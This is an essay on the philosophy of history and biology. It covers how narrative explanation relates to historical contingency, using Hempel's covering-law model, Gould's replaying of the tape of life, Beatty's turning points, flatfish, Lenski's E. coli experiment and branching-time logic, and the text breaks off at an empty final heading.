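# Narrative explanation and historical contingency

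## What a narrative explanation is, and why contingency matters to it

A narrative explanation accounts for a particular outcome by tracing the connected sequence of events that led to it. Historians explain wars and revolutions this way. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, observes that many geologists, palaeontologists and evolutionary biologists do the same for mass extinctions, shifts of climate and the origin of particular traits. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, give the example of the Hawaiian Islands, which lie in a line with the biggest at the eastern end. The usual explanation is that undersea volcanoes erupted one after another as the Pacific plate moved across a hot spot in the earth's mantle, and the youngest island is the biggest because it has had the least time to erode.

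Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether narratives explain anything and, if they do, what makes them explanatory. One answer appeals to historical contingency, the idea that some outcomes depended on events that could have gone differently. John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, has developed this answer in detail.

### A lost battle

In an invented battle, a fleet with more ships than its enemy, and guns as good, sails out at dawn and has lost by evening. A survivor explains that the admiral had a stroke before the fighting began, having told nobody his plan. The deputy who took over, not knowing that the left wing was supposed to hang back, sent it forward. This opened a gap in the line, and the enemy sailed through it.

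The survivor's account explains why this fleet lost by giving the steps that took it from a strong position at dawn to a beaten one at dusk, each of which brought about the next. It would not help somebody who wanted to know what generally decides battles at sea. Numbers and guns have a good deal to do with that, although in this battle they favoured the fleet that lost.

The flagship's log might hold most of the same facts. At dawn the admiral falls ill; at half past six the wind backs to the west; at seven the crew eats; at eight the left wing advances; at nine enemy ships pass through the line. A log like this is a chronicle, a list of events in order of time with nothing about how they are connected. Nobody could work out from it whether the wind or the meal mattered. The survivor leaves out both and adds that the deputy advanced *because* he did not know the plan, and that the enemy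 got through *because* he advanced. According to Morgan and Wise (2017), in *Narrative science and narrative knowing*, scholars of narrative distinguish it from chronicle by such links. They add that a scientist who joins events by cause has already moved some way towards explaining them. Farrell mentions another mark of narrative, which comes from the philosopher David Hull. The events all bear on one continuing thing, the narrative's central subject, which here is the fleet.

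Some explanations are told as stories but do not depend on being told that way. For example, one can narrate how petrol enters a car's tank and ends up moving the car. According to Farrell, the mechanism of the engine explains the motion, and the narration only describes that mechanism. A labelled diagram would do as well. The question is whether any explanations need their narrative form.

### Hempel's covering laws

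Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, thought that none did. In a 1942 article, "The Function of General Laws in History", he held that explanation has the same logical structure in history as in physics: to explain an event is to derive it from general laws together with initial conditions. Dray (1957), in *Laws and Explanation in History*, a book written against this view, called it the covering-law model, because the explainer "covers" a case with a law. An explanation on the model has three parts:

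- *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ: statements that certain events or conditions occurred at certain times and places;
- *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₘ: general laws;
- *E*: a statement that the event in question occurred.

Hempel set two requirements. There must be reasonably good evidence for the conditions and for the laws, and *E* must follow logically from the two together. (He also allowed for laws that only make the event probable.)

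Hempel's example was a car radiator that bursts on a cold night. The conditions are that the car stood in the street until morning, the radiator was full of water and its cap tight, the temperature fell below freezing, and the metal could bear only so much pressure. The laws concern the temperature at which water freezes and the rise in pressure when it freezes in a closed space. Given these conditions and laws, the radiator has to burst. The car's owner would probably tell a story about forgetting the antifreeze, but Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, points out that one can recast that story as a derivation of Hempel's kind. The derivation explains everything the story did, so the narrative form was not essential.

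Someone who knew the conditions and the laws the evening before could have used a derivation like this to tell the owner what to expect. Karl Popper, who claimed to have been the first to put the model forward, in 1935, himself concluded that using a theory to predict an event and using it to explain the event are two applications of the same logic.

Hempel knew that historians hardly ever write like this, and Dray reports the two reasons he gave. Often the laws are so familiar that nobody bothers to state them. Popper's example was the first partition of Poland in 1772. A historian who says that Poland could not resist the combined power of Russia, Prussia and Austria is tacitly using the law that, when two armies are about equally well armed and led, one with vastly more men always wins. Other laws are hard to state precisely without contradicting the evidence. The historian then offers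 what Hempel called an "explanation sketch", "a more or less vague indication of the laws and initial conditions" that further research has to fill out.

Hempel would count the survivor's account of the battle as a sketch. Popper's law doesn't apply, because it holds only for forces that are equally well led, and after the admiral's stroke they were not. "Fleets lose when their admirals have strokes" would not work either, because a capable deputy may still win. A law that fitted the case would have to include the secret plan, the left wing and the gap, and it is far from obvious that anyone knows such a law. Hempel saw this as a defect in the explanation, not as a sign that historians explain events in some other way.

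Few philosophers still hold Hempel's view of history. The main reason, according to Little's *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), is that the social sciences have never produced laws strong enough to entail a war or a revolution. Little thinks no such laws exist. But Roth observes that philosophers still make one of the demands behind Hempel's model. They want to know what justifies moving from the events in a story to its outcome, if no law does.

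### Replaying the tape of life

In the late 1970s the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, partly in work with the geneticist Richard Lewontin, accused sociobiologists of telling "just-so stories" about human behaviour. A decade later, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), he treated narrative as the proper form of historical explanation. He built the book around a thought experiment in which the tape of life is rewound to some point in the past, everything after that point is erased, and the tape runs again. Would the new history look anything like the old one? Gould was thinking of the animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Many very different kinds of animal lived then, and only a few left descendants. Among them was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of the vertebrates, including people. If the survivors were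 simply better adapted, they would survive in every replay. Gould suspected that extinction had been more like a lottery among animals with equal chances. In that case *Pikaia* would die out in some replays, and people might never evolve. He expected any replay to lead evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken".

Gould's descriptions of the experiment vary. In one passage the tape restarts "from an identical starting point". In another, somebody first alters an early event "ever so slightly". Beatty (2017) argues in *Replaying Life's Tape: No Miracles Required* that these are different experiments. A replay from an identical start tests whether the same past can lead to different futures. If someone first changes an early event, the replay tests only whether a small early difference makes a large difference later, and leaves out how that small difference could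 have come about.

### Two senses of "contingent"

Two ideas of contingency underlie this, and Beatty (2006) had already distinguished them in *Replaying Life's Tape*. He called them the "unpredictability" and "causal-dependence" versions, though his later terms are clearer.

An event is **contingent per se** if, given what came before, it might not have happened or might have happened differently. An event is **contingent upon** an earlier one if it depends causally on that earlier event, so that a different earlier event would have led to a different result.

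Contingency per se and contingency upon can each occur without the other. Beatty illustrates this with a marble in a bowl. A marble released anywhere inside the rim rolls to the bottom, so its final position doesn't depend on where it started. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the marble starts from the left or the right. The starting side is contingent per se, if we grant that the coin could have landed the other way, but the resting place is not contingent upon the starting side.

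The radiator is the opposite case. Its bursting was contingent upon the missing antifreeze, because it would have survived the night with antifreeze. But once the car was left in the frost with plain water in its radiator, the radiator had to burst, so the bursting was not contingent per se.

Beatty illustrates causal dependence in evolution with whales and fish. Neither has legs, and swimming animals are better off without them. Yet whales still have a rudimentary pelvis because, unlike fish, they descend from animals that walked on four legs. Natural selection started with different bodies in the two groups and did not completely erase the difference. The form of a whale is therefore contingent upon its ancestry. The pelvis does not show whether the same ancestors, in the same seas, might have produced something other than whales, which is a separate question.

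Beatty also describes a combined notion, which he finds throughout the philosophy of history, in which earlier states are necessary or nearly necessary for the outcome but not sufficient for it. The lost battle is an example. Without the stroke the fleet would probably have won, so the loss was contingent upon it. But the stroke might not have come that morning, and even after it came, the deputy might have kept the left wing where it was. The stroke and the deputy's order are both turning points, events that could have gone another way and that made a difference to the outcome.

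Ereshefsky and Turner explain the combined notion with a branching diagram that Beatty uses. From a starting point A, history can go to B₁ or B₂, and from B₁ to C₁ or C₂. Here A is the fleet before dawn, B₁ is the admiral having a stroke, B₂ is the admiral staying healthy, and C₁ and C₂ are the deputy sending the left wing forward or holding it back. The philosopher Eric Desjardins adds probabilities to the branches. If each fork is an even chance, the probability of the fatal order before dawn is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a good doctor had reduced the chance of a stroke to 0.2, the probability of the order would have been 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In Desjardins's version, an outcome depends on its history when its probability changes with what happened earlier.

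One can easily describe a chain of causes without including contingency per se, as Gould did in *Wonderful Life*. In a historical explanation, he wrote, E arose because D came before it, and C, B and A before that; if any of these stages had not occurred, or had gone differently, E would not exist, or would exist in a substantially altered form. This description could also be true of a row of falling dominoes. Beatty objects that it covers only what E was contingent upon, and Ereshefsky and Turner accept that as a reading of the passage.

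Both senses of contingency involve events that did not happen, and two more terms help in discussing them. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "had the admiral been well, the fleet would have won". Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, a replay from an identical starting point always runs exactly as before, so nothing is contingent per se in the strict sense. Many things would still be contingent upon something else, as the radiator was upon its antifreeze.

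An outcome is contingent in the minimal sense if it could have been otherwise. When biologists call an outcome contingent, they tend to mean that it was also improbable. Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, illustrates both senses with Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where two roads are named after Chicago biologists. The roads could have had other names, and it was improbable that they would get these ones. An event with a nine in ten chance of happening is still contingent in the minimal sense, because it might not have happened.

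These distinctions help to state the difference between the radiator and the battle. By bedtime, everything that mattered to the radiator was in place or practically certain to be, and a derivation from laws leaves out nothing in the owner's story. Before dawn on the day of the battle, some of the events that would decide it had not happened yet and did not have to happen. Beatty's argument that stories suit contingent outcomes begins from cases like the battle. The question is whether he is right that a story is the fitting form for explaining them and, if so, what a story provides that a derivation or a bare list of causes does not.

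## Beatty's argument that stories suit contingent outcomes

Beatty has made his case in several articles: "When What Had to Happen Was Not Bound to Happen" (2011, with Isabel Carrera), "What Are Narratives Good For?" (2016), and "Narrative Possibility and Narrative Explanation" (2017). Roth quotes the 2011 article at length, and Ereshefsky and Turner report the 2016 one in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the argument.

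The title of Beatty and Carrera's 2011 paper contains most of the idea. According to them, history matters to an outcome when a particular past had to happen for the outcome to come about, and that past "was not bound to happen, but did". The admiral more or less had to have his stroke for the fleet to lose, but nothing before dawn guaranteed that he would. The example involves both senses of contingency, since the defeat was contingent upon the stroke and the stroke was contingent per se. Showing that stories suit such outcomes takes a further argument, because one could also write down the turning points of a battle as a list of causes.

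### Why tell it step by step

Beatty has a generous idea of what a story is. Anyone who relates what happened, one event at a time, is telling one, so people can make a story of almost anything. Few of these stories are worth telling. The linguist William Labov remarked that listeners meet a pointless story with "So what?", and Beatty wants to know which explanations in story form would survive that reply. Put together from his various statements, the argument runs roughly as follows:

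1. It is worth narrating how an outcome came about only if the audience could not work it out from the beginning of the story and general principles.
2. If an event is contingent per se, what came before does not settle whether it will happen. Nobody can work it out from there, so the storyteller has to supply it.
3. An event helps to explain the outcome only if it made a difference, so that the outcome was contingent upon it.
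4. Some outcomes came about through events that were both contingent per se and consequential, which is to say through turning points.
5. A storyteller can give the turning points one at a time, in the order in which they arose, and can show what else was possible at each.

Stories are therefore a good way of explaining outcomes that came about through turning points.

The first step excludes stories that are tedious because their outcome is predictable, such as the marble's trip to the bottom of the bowl. The third step excludes unpredictable events that are tedious to narrate because they don't affect the outcome. If the fleet's cook burned the porridge on the morning of the battle, nobody could have deduced it from the ships' position at dawn, but it made no difference to the battle. Beatty finds both requirements in the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s about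 what makes a story worth following. Gallie thought that unpredictable developments stand out against a background of predictable ones as "worth making a story of". He thought it even more important that the earlier events be necessary conditions for the later ones.

A defender of Hempel can answer the second step by pointing out that the covering-law model doesn't require all the initial conditions to hold at the same time. One could list the stroke at dawn and the deputy's order at eight among the conditions, add whatever laws connect orders, gaps and defeats, and derive the loss. If there are such laws, the derivation is a good one. But whoever wrote it had to learn of the stroke and the order separately, because neither followed from how things stood the night before. The finished derivation lists them alongside the number of guns, with nothing to distinguish what was settled before dawn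 from what was still open. Beatty and Carrera say that an account of such an outcome has to proceed "stepwise", because some stages require information that nobody could derive from the previous ones. An outcome with more of these stages has more points at which history matters.

Beatty states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the 2016 article he writes that narratives are "especially good at representing contingency", which allows that other formats might represent it well too. Farrell takes him to be recommending a useful format for very contingent histories, not identifying a separate kind of explanation. Yet Roth quotes a line from the same article in which turning points "make narratives essential". The five steps support only the weaker wording, because a branching tree, which Beatty himself likes to draw, also shows the turning points in order with their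 alternatives if the actual path is marked in red. Reading along the red line could itself count as telling the story, but only in a broad sense of "story".

Beatty argues that events would not be worth narrating in an entirely deterministic world if the reader knew the laws of nature and all the relevant initial conditions. This reader could infer the state of things at any later time, so a storyteller would have nothing to add. But the example removes both the openness of events and the reader's ignorance. Somebody in a deterministic world who didn't know about the admiral's arteries would still need to hear about the stroke. Beatty also seems to want the stronger claim that events must be open, because in a manuscript with Desjardins and Crawford he holds that "history only really matters in an indeterministic world". Philosophers dispute whether narrative explanation requires such openness,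 and Morgan and Wise find talk of determinism and indeterminism unhelpful here.

Beatty's test is whether the outcome was foreseeable from the initial events, so his argument applies even when the reader already knows how things ended. Historians usually announce the outcome in the title and then go back to tell how it came about.

In his lecture *Narrating Chance* (2014), Beatty argued that each event in a story removes some possibilities but also changes which ones can arise next. He rejected the impression that a story includes chance only to eliminate it by the end. Once the admiral had his stroke, the fleet could no longer win under his direction, but it became possible that a deputy, not knowing the plan, would send the left wing forward. Beatty thinks chance plays a similar role in natural selection, which is one of his reasons for finding narrative so well suited to Darwinian explanations.

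### What Gould's formula leaves out

In Gould's formula, E arose because D, C, B and A came before it. Beatty objects, on the basis of the same argument, that this covers only what E was contingent upon. *On the nature of evolutionary explanations*, a discussion of the biologist Walter Bock's views, calls Gould's formula the classic definition of historical narrative.

The formula's omission of contingency per se matters because contingency per se is what makes an intermediate stage indispensable to the explanation. If none of the stages could have gone otherwise, A leads inevitably to B, B to C, and so on to E. It may still be true, as Gould says, that a different C would have produced a different E. But anybody who knew A and the relevant laws could show that E was to be expected without mentioning the stages in between. Those stages might be interesting, but they would be like the positions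 of the marble on its way down the bowl. If C was contingent per se, however, one can get from A only as far as B, and then one has to learn that C happened and not something else.

Chance plays a large part in Gould's replays of the tape of life, so he did not overlook it in general. According to MSUToday (2018), Michigan State University's news site, he often conflated contingency as dependence with contingency as chance, which is partly why people still argue about his thought experiment. The conflation is a problem in this passage in particular, because Gould was explaining how narrative explanation works.

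### The paths not taken

Beatty relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, in which explaining an outcome means showing what would have made a difference to it, or in Woodward's phrase, answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". On this account, something that never happened, such as the admiral being in good health that morning, can help to explain what did happen, even though it caused nothing.

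On the morning of the battle, the admiral had a stroke and the enemy's flags were red. Both facts precede the defeat, but only the stroke helps to explain it. With a healthy admiral, the left wing would have hung back and the line would have held, whereas the fleet would still have lost if the enemy had flown blue flags. To tell which fact helps to explain the defeat, one has to consider what would have happened if the morning had gone differently.

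On Woodward's account this is true of causal explanations generally, including that of the burst radiator. Beatty asks for something more. He and his co-authors require the alternative to be historically possible, meaning that it was open at that point in the actual course of events, and not just consistent with logic or with physics. A gale at seven in the morning would have saved the fleet by driving everybody back to harbour, and no law of physics forbids gales. But if the weather was settled for three hundred miles around, no gale was on its way. The deputy, on the other hand, really could have waited. (So at any rate one would ordinarily say. What makes it true is a harder matter.)

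Literary scholars thought about such possibilities before philosophers of biology did, and Beatty borrows freely from them. One of his terms for a turning point is "kernel", which the critic Seymour Chatman used for an event at which a plot could take one of several directions. Chatman contrasted kernels with "satellites", minor events that one could delete without disturbing the plot. In the flagship's log, the stroke is a kernel and breakfast is a satellite. Raphaël Baroni reports in *The Garden of Forking Paths* that the older formalist and structuralist theories largely neglected unrealised story lines, whereas theorists now find it almost impossible to discuss plot or narrative interest without them.

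Beatty borrows two more ideas, both about unrealised story lines. The narrative theorist Gerald Prince gave the name "the disnarrated" to everything that does not happen in a text but that the narrator mentions anyway, as a negative or a hypothesis. Suppose the survivor of the battle says that the deputy thought of sending a boat to ask the admiral's servant about the plan, but decided there was no time. The survivor has disnarrated a boat trip, and in doing so has pointed to a moment at which the battle might have gone differently.

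"Sideshadowing" comes from Gary Saul Morson, a scholar of Russian literature who developed the idea in *Narrative and Freedom* (1994), largely from Dostoevsky and Tolstoy. He meant it as the opposite of foreshadowing. If the survivor began with gulls deserting the flagship at dawn as an omen of defeat, he would be treating the defeat as already fixed by then. A writer who uses sideshadowing shows what else could have happened, so that the actual event looks like one of several that were possible at the time.

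The two notions overlap, but disnarration is broader. If the survivor mentions a sailor who hoped all morning that the approaching ships were friendly, that is disnarration too, even though the ships were never going to be friendly. Only some disnarrated events were historically possible, and those are the ones Beatty needs. He also uses them for a different purpose than the critics did. A novelist may want readers to feel that the characters were free, whereas Beatty wants the alternatives because they provide the comparison that makes an event explanatory. He thinks a worthwhile narrative need only contain the alternatives implicitly, so a historian doesn't have to write out every one.

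In their introduction to the collection that includes the 2017 article, Morgan and Wise mention regret among the things that tracing a history backwards in Beatty's manner can reveal. Regret is a good everyday example of the comparison. The survivor may bitterly regret that the admiral told nobody his plan, but he would hardly regret that the sea was salt, even if the fleet would have won on a freshwater lake.

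Farrell is not persuaded that the alternatives make narrative special. She argues that alternative histories in the historical sciences are only alternative hypotheses, which scientists in every field compare. This seems to confuse rival hypotheses about what happened with claims about what could have happened, which historians keep separate. The suggestion that the admiral was poisoned is a rival hypothesis, and a doctor's report might refute it. But somebody who says that the deputy could have held the left wing back agrees that he did not. Evidence about what the deputy actually did therefore won't count against the claim, although evidence about his character or his standing orders might. Farrell makes a stronger point when she observes that scientists who reject indeterminism also put forward narrative explanations, and presumably do not find them by looking for events that were not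 yet determined.

### The eye of the flatfish

Beatty develops his account most fully with flatfish. Sole, halibut and turbot lie on one side on the sea floor and have both eyes on the side that faces up. The obvious explanation is that a fish in this position can use two eyes there, and natural selection favours useful traits. Beatty points out that this is an odd way to explain something that evolved, because it mentions only present circumstances. It implies that flatfish, like the marble, were certain to arrive at the best position wherever they started.

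In 1871 the zoologist St George Jackson Mivart, a critic of Darwin, saw the difficulty of explaining flatfish by natural selection. Their ancestors had one eye on each side, as other fish do. Darwin's theory requires a series of slight changes from those ancestors to the modern fish, each an advantage in its own right. But if a fish lies on its side with one eye in the sand, a descendant whose lower eye is slightly nearer the top of its head still has that eye in the sand, so the change seems to give it no advantage. Darwin discussed the objection in the last edition of the *Origin of Species*, but he did not explain the first steps by natural selection. He supposed that young fish strained to look upwards with the lower eye, that the straining shifted the eye a little, and that their offspring inherited the shift.

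A better answer may come from the habits of living flounders, which sometimes prop themselves up on their fins to look around and lunge at prey. This lifts the lower eye clear of the sand. In a fish that already does this, an eye slightly nearer the top of the head sees slightly better than one facing straight down, and each further shift helps a little more. In Beatty's story, therefore, the ancestors first took to lying flat, then to raising their heads, and then the eye began to move. Without the raised head, a small shift of the eye would have done no good and probably some harm.

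Head-raising is a turning point in this story because moving the eye would have brought no benefit without it. Lying flat did not guarantee that head-raising would evolve, and nothing guaranteed that the fish would lie flat to begin with. Groupers also hunt near the bottom but have never started lying flat. Three traits can arise in six different orders, but on Beatty's account natural selection could have produced them in only one. Explaining the eyes by their present usefulness is not false, but it leaves out this history.

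Beatty thinks that how far back such a story should go depends on what puzzles the person asking. The zoologist Gerd von Wahlert started earlier, with upright fish that lay on their sides only to rest, as some triggerfish and wrasses still do. If they then stayed down longer and longer after waking, because prey and predators were less likely to notice them, they might gradually have come to live on their sides. This helps explain how the fish came to live flat, but it doesn't help much with Mivart's question about the eye.

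Fossils of flatfish with partly migrated eyes came to light in 2008, but biologists have no generally accepted account of the first steps, so the head-raising story is so far a promising hypothesis. Beatty's reasons for thinking that head-raising mattered are better than his reasons for thinking that it might not have happened. One of the latter is that generations of naturalists who puzzled over flatfish failed to foresee it, but people fail to foresee many things that were bound to happen. The comparison with groupers is more relevant, though groupers differ from the ancestors of flatfish in other ways too.

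### The branching tree in numbers

Some arithmetic on Beatty's branching tree shows why a turning point has to meet both requirements. History starts at A and goes to B₁ with probability *p*, or otherwise to B₂. After B₁, the outcome C₁ has probability *a*. After B₂, it has probability *b*. The chance of C₁, as seen from A, is then

*P*(C₁) = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If both forks are even and C₁ can be reached only through B₁, then *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. This is the case of the deputy's fatal order, where C₁ has a probability of 0.25, or 0.1 if *p* is only 0.2. Lowering the probability of B₁ lowers that of C₁ in proportion, and B₁ is clearly a turning point.

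If B₂ leads to C₁ just as often as B₁ does, *b* is also 0.5. With *p* at 0.5, the chance of C₁ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With *p* at 0.2, it is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 again, and it stays the same for any *p* between 0 and 1. B₁ is still contingent per se, but it is no longer a turning point for C₁, because C₁ no longer depends on it. In the battle, a healthy admiral would have been exactly as likely as his deputy to send the left wing forward. The stroke would be just as sudden and sad, but it would not explain the advance, and a survivor who cited it as the explanation could fairly be asked Labov's "So what?".

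Most real forks lie somewhere in between. The formula can also be written as *P*(C₁) = *b* + *p* × (*a* − *b*), where *a* − *b* measures how much depends on the fork. The last two rows of the table show a case where only a little depends on it.

| Chance of B₁ (*p*) | Chance of C₁ after B₁ (*a*) | Chance of C₁ after B₂ (*b*) | Chance of C₁ seen from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
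| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.42 |

The probability of the outcome also changes as the story goes on. In the first row, C₁ starts with a probability of 0.25. B₁ raises this to 0.5, whereas B₂ would have reduced it to 0. Beatty and Carrera say that the outcome of a good narrative may seem improbable at the beginning but should not seem so at the end, and the tree shows how both can be true of the same event.

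Desjardins, who thinks about historicity in these probabilistic terms, gave three conditions for it in 2011:

- there were several possible past states;
- there were several possible outcomes;
- the probability of a given outcome changes with the historical conditions that actually came about.

The possibility of several outcomes corresponds to Beatty's "contingency per se", and the change in probability is a graded version of his "contingency upon". When B₂ leads to C₁ as often as B₁ does, there are still two possible past states and two possible outcomes, but C₁ is not historical with respect to that fork because its probability doesn't depend on which state occurred. Desjardins sets no upper limit on how probable an outcome may be, so an outcome that was likely from the start can still count as historical.

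He also distinguishes two ways in which the past can matter. An outcome may depend on its initial conditions, or it may be path-dependent, meaning that it depends on what happened along the way. An urn with one red ball and one white ball illustrates path dependence. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Every run begins with the same two balls, so differences in the final mixture can't come from the start. But if the first ball drawn is red, the chance that the second is red rises from one half to two thirds, and the early draws continue to influence the later ones. Ereshefsky's *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* (2014) applies the idea to new species. A population that splits off from its parent species need not differ from it intrinsically at that moment, because the path it is on makes it the beginning of a new species.

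### Twelve flasks

Beatty and Carrera use a case in which biologists have been able to test for both kinds of contingency. The biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from identical cells and let them evolve in identical conditions. The broth in the flasks contained citrate, which *E. coli* ordinarily cannot feed on when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population could feed on it, but the other eleven still could not.

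National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* explains why this was so surprising. Each population had gone through billions of mutations, and every typical one had probably occurred several times, but the ability had appeared only once. The experiment put the odds of a bacterium developing it in any given generation at about one in ten trillion. The ability may have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or it may have depended on earlier changes that only this population had undergone.

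The researchers could find out because they had frozen samples of every population at intervals of 500 generations. Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's laboratory, thawed samples from different points in the successful population's past and let each evolve again. If one rare mutation was enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. Samples from the first 15,000 generations never evolved it, but later samples did so repeatedly. The population had acquired something in between that made it possible for the ability to evolve.

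On the branching tree, the early samples are at A and the later ones at B₁. The replays show that the outcome became more likely between A and B₁, which is good evidence that the ability was contingent upon an earlier change. The evidence for contingency per se comes from comparing the flasks, since eleven other populations with the same start and the same surroundings turned out differently. Few historians or students of flatfish can hope for both kinds of evidence.

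Blount, whom Roth quotes, expects traits that depend on an accidental history to evolve only rarely and to appear long after they would first have been useful. The citrate ability fits, because citrate had been in the flasks from the first day. But researchers have a chronicle of the mutations and only part of the narrative. Blount reports that they know which mutations occurred but have found it very difficult to work out how the earlier ones helped the ability evolve. He compares this to the position of a historian who knows which events took place but not their impact or their relationships.

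Citrate may also be an unusually favourable example. Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, find that repeatable outcomes are common when biologists replay evolution in the laboratory, at least if different mutations in the same gene count as the same outcome. They add that the effects of history grow as lineages accumulate differences. The twelve populations also started with the same genes and conditions but not with every molecule in the same place, so a determinist can still say that they diverged because of differences too small to control.

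## In what sense the alternatives were open

If the determinist is right about Lenski's flasks, one population was always going to evolve the ability to feed on citrate when it did, and the other eleven were not. Beatty seems to need the alternatives to be more open than that. In a manuscript that Ereshefsky and Turner quote, he and his co-authors hold that history matters to an outcome when events could have taken another course and would then have ended differently. The other course must have been historically possible, so their view depends heavily on what "historically" adds to "possible".

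The philosopher Thomas Müller gives two examples in *Branching in the landscape of possibilities*. In the first, a man standing in the rain thinks that he could have brought an umbrella. It was on the hatstand when he went out, and he had only to pick it up. In the second, two spheres of solid gold, each the size of the moon, collide head-on at 517 metres per second. No law of physics forbids this, and a physicist could work out fairly accurately what would follow. But there may be no moment, past or future, from which events could lead to such a collision. Of the two, only taking the umbrella passes Beatty's test.

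To pass, an alternative has to branch off from the actual past at some particular moment, with everything before that moment left as it was. Historical possibilities therefore have dates, and they expire. The man could take the umbrella while he stood in his hall, and once he is out in the street he can't have taken it. Müller writes this as

*P*◇φ ∧ ¬◇φ,

where *P* means "it was the case that", ◇ means "it is possible that" and ¬ means "not". In words, φ used to be possible and no longer is. Physical possibility does not lapse in this way, because it concerns situations under a general description, with no date attached.

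Anyone who calls an alternative historically possible ought to say when it was possible. Three weeks before the battle, a gale on the morning itself, which would have saved the fleet, may have been possible, but by six o'clock on the day, in settled weather, it no longer was.

### A tree with one trunk

On the metaphysical reading of Beatty's requirement, both branches were open given the laws of nature and the whole of the past up to the turning point. Logicians model this with branching time. Müller traces the model to a 1958 letter from Saul Kripke to the logician Arthur Prior, which contains what may be the first branching-time tree in logic. In *Towards a New Theory of Historical Counterfactuals*, Wawer and Wroński (2015) describe branching time as a natural way to represent how possibilities change over time, since some things cease to be possible.

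The model consists of moments, some earlier than others. A moment can have two successors neither of which comes before the other, so the tree may fork towards the future. It may not fork towards the past. Any two moments that are both earlier than a third lie on a single line, which is the model's way of making the past settled. A complete path through the tree is called a history. A tree for the lost battle has three of them:

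- Before dawn
  - The admiral stays well (history 1)
  - The admiral has a stroke
    - The deputy holds the left wing back (history 2)
    - The deputy sends the left wing forward (history 3, the actual one)

Before dawn all three histories are available. After the stroke only 2 and 3 remain, and after eight o'clock only 3 does. Something is settled at a moment if it is true on every history that passes through that moment, and historically possible if it is true on at least one. So at half past seven it is settled that the admiral has had a stroke. If the fleet loses on history 3 but not on history 2, its defeat is historically possible at that time but not settled.

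The tree also shows how easily people put a counterfactual at the wrong time. Khaitovich (2021), in *Counterfactuals in Branching Time*, imagines a debating tournament in which Aristotle meets Berkeley and the winner goes on to face Chrysippus. Aristotle wins. During the next round, a supporter of Chrysippus says that Chrysippus would win easily if he were debating Berkeley. But Berkeley is out, so no history that passes through that moment includes such a debate. The supporter needs to talk about what was open before the first round, and say that if Berkeley had beaten Aristotle and gone on to meet Chrysippus, Chrysippus would have won. Someone who blames the lost battle on the deputy's order is likewise talking about what was open before eight o'clock.

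Khaitovich adopts Wawer and Wroński's distinction between plain and historical counterfactuals. Plain counterfactuals don't need a tree, because nobody has to imagine a different course of events to see that if the square root of 2 were rational, it could be written as a ratio of two whole numbers. Beatty needs historical counterfactuals, such as the claim that John would not be driving in the dark if he hadn't been late.

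Müller thinks the world really does branch. An atom of actinium-226 decays into thorium-226 in about 83 per cent of cases, but it can also decay in two other ways. Physicists measured such ratios before they had quantum mechanics to explain them. He mentions the deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics only to dismiss them. Atomic decay is very different from a deputy admiral's decision, however. Müller's larger examples include the spread of epidemics and the rise and fall of populations, for which there is no widely accepted deterministic model. That could be because such processes are not deterministic, or because nobody has built one.

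### Whether historians need indeterminism

Ereshefsky and Turner object that Beatty doesn't need to link narrative to indeterminism. Doing so takes a side in a metaphysical dispute, when he only set out to say what narratives are good for. They would explain the need for narratives by people's lack of information, and they recommend agnosticism, at least for now, about whether the world is deterministic. Even in a deterministic world, people would not know most of the events that led to an outcome and would want somebody to tell them. Ereshefsky and Turner also note that Gould, whose replays of the tape of life Beatty discusses at length, denied that contingency was "the titration of determinism by randomness".

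Farrell calls indeterminacy "a hard pill to swallow" for many scientists, but she sees that Beatty can't leave it out. Without it he has only causal dependence, which every causal explanation involves, so he can no longer say which sequences of causes deserve to be told as stories.

He might try to keep the tree and give up indeterminism. Khaitovich describes one way to do this, from the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose that the past and the laws of nature together determine that a woman will raise her hand. If she had not raised it, either the past would have been different or a law of nature would have failed. Lewis accepted the second option and imagined a small "local miracle" just before the act, after which events leave their predetermined course. According to Khaitovich, Placek and Müller found this position ambivalent, which is understandable, since a tree that forks at miracles has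 almost the same shape as one that forks at chance events.

If Beatty adopted Lewis's version, he would lose his sharp line between alternatives that were open and those that were not. In a deterministic world, it would take a miracle for the deputy to hold back the left wing, just as it would for a gale to blow. One can still say that the deputy's miracle is smaller, because it involves perhaps a few nerve cells, while the gale's involves the air over several hundred miles of sea. Historical possibility then comes in degrees, which may be no great loss, because historians already talk about it that way.

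Beatty would do better to use a sense of randomness that Ereshefsky and Turner mention. Biologists call genetic drift random, and people call the toss of a fair coin random, without meaning that nothing determines the result. A probability of one half can be a fact about how often such coins land heads, even if microscopic influences fix the result of each toss. Beatty could say that turning points are open in this sense. The kinds of facts historians find out, such as the number of ships, the state of the crews and the admiral's standing orders, did not settle whether the admiral would have a stroke that morning. Beatty's case for telling the story step by step would survive, because it requires only that nobody could infer the later stages from the earlier ones. He would have to withdraw the claim that history really matters only in an indeterministic world, and a replay from an identical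 start would lose its interest, but neither loss seems serious.

### Openness as ignorance

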